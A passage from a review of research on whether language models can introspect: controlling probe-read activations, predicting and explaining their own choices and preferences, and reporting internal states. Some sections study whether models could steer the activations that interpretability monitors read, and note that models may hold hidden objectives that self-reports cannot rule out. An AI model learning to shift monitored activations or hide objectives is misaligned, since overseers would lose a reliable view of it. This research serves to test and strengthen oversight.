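Some sessions rewarded one property, such as a positive tone, some rewarded its opposite by subtracting the score from 100, and some gave random scores. The experiment covered four open-weight models (two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen3), five layers of each, and three datasets, about sentiment, morality and truth. Each dataset supplied about 250 sentences. The sentiment sentences were neutral so that the score could move either way. After each turn, the researchers separately asked the model whether it judged the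 sentence positive or negative, or an equivalent question for the other datasets.

On the sentiment sentences, the probe's output at the middle layer rose over the 50 turns in every condition, even when the scores were random, so the rise alone is not evidence that the model learned from the scores.

Aoki and colleagues therefore compared the sessions that rewarded opposite properties. In 45 of 120 comparisons, the last turn showed a significant difference in the right direction. This happened in 24 of 40 comparisons for sentiment but 8 of 40 for truth, and in 19 of 30 for Qwen3-8B but 6 of 30 for Qwen3-32B. Every effect was below 0.5 on the standard scales for effect size, which for the probe's output means less than half a standard deviation. If outputs follow a bell curve, a difference of half a standard deviation would make the output of a random session that rewarded positivity higher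 than that of one that rewarded negativity about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

These tests looked only for differences in the right direction, but the published p-values also reveal differences in the wrong direction. Of the 60 comparisons that used the probe's output, 24 were significant in the right direction, and in at least 11 others the output clearly moved in the wrong direction. In Qwen3-8B, this happened on all three datasets at the layer a quarter of the way through the network. The scores evidently affected the activations, but a model that had worked out how to raise its scores should not move so reliably in the wrong direction.

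The probes classified 73.1% of new sentences correctly on average. Their errors matter little for a test of control, since a model could learn to raise any score that depends on its activations in a fixed way. They matter more for the models' judgements of the sentence, because if a probe tracks sentiment poorly, raising its score may not make the model call the sentence positive.

In another test, the prompt revealed that the score came from a probe on the model's activations, without naming the property. The models did no better, with 38 of 120 comparisons significant.

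Aoki and colleagues accept that a model could fail their test and still have the ability. The models' activations may also have varied too little for trial and error to work. The models always chose the most likely token and nearly always repeated the sentence exactly, so their activations could vary only because the conversation kept growing.

### Letting another model write the sentences

Weak results with a fixed sentence do not prove that models in the earlier experiment relied on patterns in the text. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok et al., 2026) tested this more directly with a version of the outsider test. One model, the writer, wrote sentences and saw scores computed from the activations of a subject, which could be the same model or a different one. If a model uses inside information to choose its sentences,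 it should move its own scores more than an equally skilled outsider can.

Five models took turns as writer and subject. The researchers used 42 measures of the activations, most chosen to be hard to guess from the text. One measure was how sharply the activations change direction from token to token. On the scale they used, nearly all of a reference set of ordinary sentences fell within a 100-point range.

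Some writers are more skilled than others, and some subjects' scores are easier to move. Baldelli and colleagues estimated both from the pairs of different models:

$$\text{effect} \approx m + a_W + b_S$$

Here $m$ is the average effect, $a_W$ is the writer's skill and $b_S$ is how easily the subject's scores move. Suppose $m$ is 7, a model's skill as a writer adds 13 and its susceptibility as a subject adds 3. We should then expect the model to move its own scores by 23 points without any inside information, so only a larger effect would suggest that it had some.

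By the twentieth turn, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, compared with sessions that used random scores. But both models moved other models' scores by similar amounts, and no model controlled its own scores significantly better than the formula predicted. Writers can therefore learn which sentences raise a score even when the measure has no familiar name. This supports the objection for directions without an obvious meaning, where it had looked weakest.

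The researchers then fixed the sentence, placing it in the model's reply themselves for 30 turns. They told the model to raise the score in some sessions and to lower it in others. For each instruction, they subtracted the result with random scores, then took the difference between the two instructions. Seven of the ten models stayed within 0.2 points of zero. The other three showed small but statistically significant control:

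| Model | Difference between "raise" and "lower" after 30 turns |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.8 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.1 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.4 points |

The effect appeared within a few turns in the two Qwen models and lasted. In Gemma, it appeared only near the end, and only when the prompt described the measure.

Word choice cannot explain these differences, so they are better evidence of inner control than the earlier experiments provide. However, random scores jump around from turn to turn, unlike real ones, and Baldelli and colleagues cannot rule out that models react to random scores differently when trying to raise a score than when trying to lower it. The effects are also tiny compared with the 24 points that Gemma achieved by choosing its words.

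Baldelli and colleagues and Aoki and colleagues both found small effects in some models, so their results disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The only model both tested, Qwen3-32B, had the fewest successes in the first study and showed no control in the second. The three models that succeeded are all from 2026 and have at least 27 billion parameters, but ten models are too few to show whether age or size matters. For researchers who read activations to find out what a model is doing, these results are mildly reassuring about the models tested so far but may not hold for later ones.

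### Changing the state and asking for a report

Reporting a state may be easier than controlling it. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) studied how strongly a model represents two competing answers. For example, a prompt falsely states that George Auriol worked in London, then asks where he worked. The right answer is Paris. The researchers took the model's activations while it reasoned and inserted them, one at a time, in place of the x in another prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about London, they counted that activation towards London. They measured an answer's strength as the share of activations that counted towards it.

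The researchers sorted these strengths into low, medium and high, showed each model 30 questions with their labels, and asked it to label new ones. Random guessing would score 33%. On factual questions, Gemma-3-27B scored 42 to 48% and Llama-3.3-70B scored 46 to 54%. On questions about what a pronoun refers to, Gemma scored 39 to 43%, and Llama was barely above chance.

An outsider might also beat chance by using clues in the prompt's wording. In Gemma, the wrong answer was typically stronger than the right one if the prompt asserted the wrong answer, but weaker if the prompt only mentioned it in passing. An outsider could learn this pattern from the examples.

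The researchers therefore added an activation that represented the wrong answer and left the text unchanged. Someone who saw only the text would have had no reason to change their guess, but Gemma's reports changed. On factual questions, it rated the wrong answer "high" 47% of the time, up from 17%, and the right answer "high" 23% of the time, down from 35%. Llama's reports also shifted on factual questions, but its reports about pronouns did not.

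So some of these reports depend on the model's internal state as well as the visible text. It is less clear whether Gemma was monitoring the strength of its belief. An added activation for London may act much like a prompt that insists on London, and Gemma may have just given the label that such prompts had in the examples.

### Naming a concept or giving a score

When a prompt names a concept, the model already has a signal for it, because training has connected the word "orange" with activations about oranges. Baldelli and colleagues cite a study by Kowalski and colleagues in which almost every model, when asked to think about a named concept while copying a sentence, made that concept easier to detect in its activations. When the model gets only a score, it first has to find a signal that works. The simple feedback controller described earlier had only one signal, so it only needed to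 adjust that signal's strength.

A name doesn't always help, though. Telling Sonnet to imagine Python code strengthened the word "Python" in its J-space but barely changed the activations that distinguish real Python. When Baldelli and colleagues used probes for properties such as negative sentiment, naming the property and suggesting what to think about did not generally help models move the score. A name may give a model more control over what it is disposed to say than over how it processes the text it is given.

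People in neurofeedback also have an advantage over these models, because their training can last for days and their brains change as they learn. A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so whatever it learns from the scores has to come from the text and activations so far. To make the comparison fairer, Li and colleagues suggest repeating biological neurofeedback with drugs that disrupt long-term changes in the connections between neurons. If learning then failed, lasting changes in the brain would probably explain much of the human success.

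The weak results so far therefore show what some models can do within 20 to 50 turns, not what a model could do if developers used the score to adjust its weights. If such training worked, we would still have to ask which part of the model had learned, as with the people who enlarged the disc, because training might change the scored activations without giving the model anything new to report.

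## Training language models to explain their own workings

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried a 1 was probably wrong, but its training had never rewarded it for describing its own method accurately. Models may therefore explain themselves badly because developers rarely train them to do it well, rather than because they can't. Several groups have tested this by training models on correct statements about themselves. They also had to find out why the training helped, since a model can learn to state true facts about itself without any special access to them.

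### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, began with statements that are easy to check. Suppose a model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". The researchers asked it what the second character of its answer to that phrase would be, and the correct reply was "u". They ran the model on the phrase separately to get its actual answer, and did not let it write out any reasoning.

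Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After 30,000 training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on prompt sets it had not trained on rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

To find out whether this required inside information, Binder and colleagues gave a second model the same training about the first one. Each model predicted itself better than the other model could:

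| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |

More examples did not close the gap. In another test, the researchers changed how GPT-4o answered by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it further to predict its own answers. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. The predictions therefore seem to depend partly on whatever produces the answers.

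Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, silently working out "Fuji" and then taking the second character, much as Sonnet worked out "spider" before giving the number of legs. This would explain why the trained models could not predict the tone of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character, since a model can't work out a whole story before its first token. The advantage also disappeared when the task was to predict whether Llama would change its answer when asked "Are you sure?" GPT-4o did about as well as Llama (76.5% and 74.5%).

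A model can predict its own answer to a question by simulating itself, without any information about how it produces that answer. Binder and colleagues concede that such predictions have no practical use, because anyone who wants the answer can run the model on the question.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model may predict itself better than another model does just because the two models differ. Similarly, someone might predict her twin's choice of film better than a stranger could by imagining what she would choose herself, without any access to her twin's mind.

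### Preferences that training put there

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain their decisions as well as predict them. They made up preferences for 100 characters, including Macbeth, who was choosing between flats. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100 for attributes such as ceiling height, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices for each character without showing them the weights.

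The researchers then asked the models to make new choices, and used those choices to estimate the weights the models were using. They asked the models to report the weights in separate conversations, so the models couldn't infer them by looking back at their choices. The table shows how well the reports correlated with the estimates.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before it learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
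| After it learned the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers trained each model on the correct weights for half the characters and tested it on the other half. A correlation of 0.54 accounts for 29% of the variation in the weights, and a correlation of 0.74 accounts for 55%. People who chose between rental homes reached a correlation of about 0.80, though with nine attributes instead of five.

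The further training also helped when the models used their own assumptions to choose for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is encouraging because nobody had put these weights into the models. But it is weaker evidence that the models have access to their own workings, because another model might share the same assumptions about Jean Valjean and guess the weights equally well. The training may also have taught the models to use the scale more sensibly.

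Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect. Training on Macbeth's choices might create a habit of choosing low ceilings and, separately, a habit of saying that Macbeth likes them. The report would then be true without depending on the weights that drive the choices.

### Do the report and the choice share a cause?

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) investigated this possibility in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They call a self-report "grounded" if it arises from the process it describes, and "introspection" only if it is also accurate. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models, whose internals anyone can inspect, and trained them only on choices.

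The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well long before it could accurately report how it chose. Early in training, its choices already correlated strongly with the intended weights (0.82), but its reports correlated only weakly with its choices (0.25). After three times as much training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The smaller models also learned to choose well, but their reports never became accurate. Two of them tended to report the opposite of what they did, and nobody has fully explained why.

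The largest model changed partly in where it stored the preferences. Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of training layer by layer and found that the later version relied on layers five or six places earlier in the network. They then trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model that normally reported badly, and its reports became markedly more accurate. Training only later layers did not have this effect.

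They suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for the parts that produce reports to use it. This makes sense because information passes through a transformer's layers in one direction. If a preference first has an effect in layer 50, layer 40 can't use it, except by reading what the model has already written.

Atkinson and colleagues then looked for a way to tell, without reading the models' reports, which models reported their preferences accurately. They made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character's preferences from the same choices, but one was built on the early version of the 32-billion-parameter model and the other on the later version. Both chose well, but only the one built on the later version reported its preferences accurately.

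For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing, and how much it contributed to reporting. If $a$ and $b$ are these two lists of scores, their similarity is

$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

A similarity score of 1 means the same parts matter in the same proportions for both tasks, and 0 means the two patterns are unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In a supporting experiment, the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

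The two groups overlap, so the measure can't reliably classify a single model. If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen accurate reporter would score higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one about 82% of the time. All the accurate reporters were built on the later version, so their higher similarity might come from that version's longer training and have little to do with accuracy. Atkinson and colleagues partly address this by comparing 100 characters within the early version. The model reported more accurately on characters with a higher similarity, but the correlation was only 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation.

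A model can give even a grounded report of this kind without observing itself choose. The same stored preference can produce both the choice and the report, just as a woman's dislike of low ceilings can make her reject a flat and also say that she dislikes them. Her statement explains her choice well, although it leaves out how her brain weighed the ceilings against the rent.

### Describing internal states

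In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026; not the Li of the neurofeedback study) went further and trained models to describe their own activations and the results of interventions. Their privileged access hypothesis is that a model trained to explain its own computations can do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them.

The models learned to answer three kinds of question. For each, the researchers used an existing interpretability method to get the correct answer.

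| Question | Example | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of text activates this direction? | "City names", if it is active on Tokyo, NYC and Paris | Automatically generated labels |
| What happens if an activation from another sentence replaces this one? | After "Paris is the capital of", the answer changes from France to Italy | Making the replacement |
| What happens if part of the prompt is missing? | Without "Hint: B", the answer to a multiple-choice question changes | Running the model without the hint |

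Training made a large difference on the second and third kinds of question. Before training, Qwen3-8B gave fully correct answers 5% of the time about its own activations and 9% about hints. After training, it scored 64% and 83%. Llama-3.1-8B, given the same training about Qwen, reached 54% and 58%. Before training, Qwen answered that a hint had mattered in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that it mattered in about half.

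Much of Qwen's failure to mention hints therefore came from a lack of training. But its success may be partly due to self-simulation. It could predict its answer without the hint by silently answering the question as if the hint weren't there, which wouldn't require any memory of how the hint had affected its original answer.

The first kind of question is about directions that have no name in advance. Li and colleagues took these from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into features much as the transcoder did for Haiku. They inserted each direction into the explainer's input as if it were a word and asked the explainer what it represented. In the table, the first score is another model's rating of how closely each description matched the feature's label. The second score measures how well someone could use descriptions of whole activations, which the explainers had not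 trained on, to predict the activation pattern.

| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained to follow instructions | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

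Llama's close relatives described its features as well as it did. Gemma-2-9B scored 43 on its own features, while the version trained to follow instructions scored 57 on those features, so the privileged access hypothesis, taken literally, is false in that case.

Li and colleagues found that explainers did better the more their activations resembled the target's. This fits the objection about twins and supports a weaker claim, that a model is better at explaining activations like its own. Another model with similar training may explain them just as well, while a less similar model needs more training to do so. All the explainers in this test also received the direction they had to describe, so the test doesn't show privileged access in the strict sense that Aoki and colleagues use, which is an advantage over an observer who sees only the text.

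Similarity is still useful in practice because it reduces the number of examples a model needs. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% of its final rating, while Qwen reached 35% of its own. Labelling features is expensive, so needing far fewer labels could save researchers much of the cost.

Training also changes the explainer's weights, so the explainer is not quite the same as the original model it is asked about. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, but say they consider explaining the original more useful. This is reasonable if researchers want a tool for studying a fixed model. If a developer instead released the explainer to the public, its explanations would describe the model as it was before this training, and someone would have to check whether they still applied.

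### Reports of temperature

The best-known negative result concerns a model's apparent ability to report its sampling temperature after writing a sentence. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, counted a correct answer as introspection because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence led to the answer.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. If a nurse takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up, he can correctly say that he has a fever, but he has not introspected. They propose that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with equal or less computation.

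The four GPT and Gemini models based their answers on how crazy or factual the sentence was. Three of the four also said "high" more often after writing about unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) than about elephants. The models' self-reports were no better than chance, and neither were the guesses of models that saw only the prompt and the sentence.

Temperature is an unusual thing to ask a model about, because the software applies it after the network has computed its probabilities. The network can detect it only from the tokens the software picks. In principle, a model could detect that it had given many of these tokens a low probability. It would have an advantage over an outsider, who would have to estimate those probabilities. The models showed no sign of doing this, but nobody had trained them to. The result is good evidence against taking untrained reports at face value,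 but we can infer little from it about what training could achieve.

The proposed definition is also hard for trained models to meet. If Llama predicts its answer by simulating itself, an outsider can predict it just as well by running Llama, which should take no more computation. Self-simulation would then not count as introspection, even if it were accurate.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review this research in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and conclude that privileged access is "possible" for some tasks under favourable conditions, but not "universal" or "reliable". Belinda Li, who led the work on internal states, is one of the review's authors. The review also cites a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which AI agents predicted a model's behaviour no better with tools for reading activations than with the transcripts alone. But it says that some failures may come from current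 training methods rather than a fundamental limit. Training a model to describe itself honestly may also make it less capable in general.

### The circularity problem

Researchers need to know the correct explanations before they can train a model to give them. Plunkett and colleagues knew them because they had chosen the model's preferences, and Binder and colleagues could run the model and see what it answered. For most questions about a model's workings, researchers have to rely on an interpretability method. Training then teaches the model to repeat the method's mistakes, and even when the method is right, the model's report adds nothing to the answer researchers already have.

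Li and colleagues examined 100 of the explainer's descriptions that had received the lowest possible rating. They attributed about 27% of these failures to the explainer and about 44% to faulty labels. The rest came from errors by the rating model and from features too rarely active to describe well. For example, one feature that responded to phrases like "rather than" and "not" was labeled as representing technical terms about computation, but the explainer correctly described it as representing comparisons and contrasts. The explainer had learned from the labels of many other features, and if the errors in those labels were mostly unrelated, no single error would have influenced it much.

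Systematic errors are more dangerous. The kind of transcoder used to trace Haiku's addition can hide intermediate steps. Suppose Haiku really did carry a 1, and the tracing method missed this in every sum. If Anthropic trained Haiku to agree with the traces, Haiku would learn to deny that it carries, and it would score perfectly when tested on new traces from the same method. At present, Haiku's claim conflicts with the trace, which gives researchers a reason to check both. The training would remove that conflict without correcting the error in the tracing method.

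Answers based on interventions are safer because they record what the model did when researchers changed something, but they cover less. For example, a model trained on the results of removing hints learns to report whether a hint changed its answer, but not how.

### When a trained report could be news

A trained self-report can save work even when other methods could have found the same information. If researchers have labels for a small share of a model's features, the model can describe the rest, and researchers can then examine the features that look important.

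Answers would be more valuable where no other method works. Developers could train a model on the minority of prompts that Lindsey and colleagues' method can trace, then ask it about the rest. Whether we should believe the answers depends on how well such training transfers to new kinds of question, and the evidence is mixed. Plunkett and colleagues' training on invented preferences also improved models' reports of their own preferences, but both kinds of preference involved weighing attributes. Binder and colleagues saw no consistent improvement on other tests of self-knowledge. Training on features raised Llama's score on whole activations by only about six points, and a trained Qwen scored lower on whole activations than an untrained Llama.

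A good test would leave one method out of the training. Researchers could train a model on feature labels and hints, then have it predict the result of an intervention unlike any in its training. Haiku might predict that erasing a certain feature would change its answer from 95 to 85, and the researchers could then erase the feature and check. If such predictions were right more often than those of a closely related model with the same training, the researchers would have learned something from the report that they could not have got from the answer key or a good guess. They would still need the intervention to prove it, but they might never have tried that intervention without the report.

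Barez and colleagues recommend using self-reports to generate hypotheses and quickly decide what to investigate. They also say that models can be trained to disclose hidden objectives with high accuracy, but that no self-report can establish that a model has none. One reason is that researchers can only train and test a model on objectives they planted or have already found, so a model could disclose all of those and still fail to mention one that nobody knows about.
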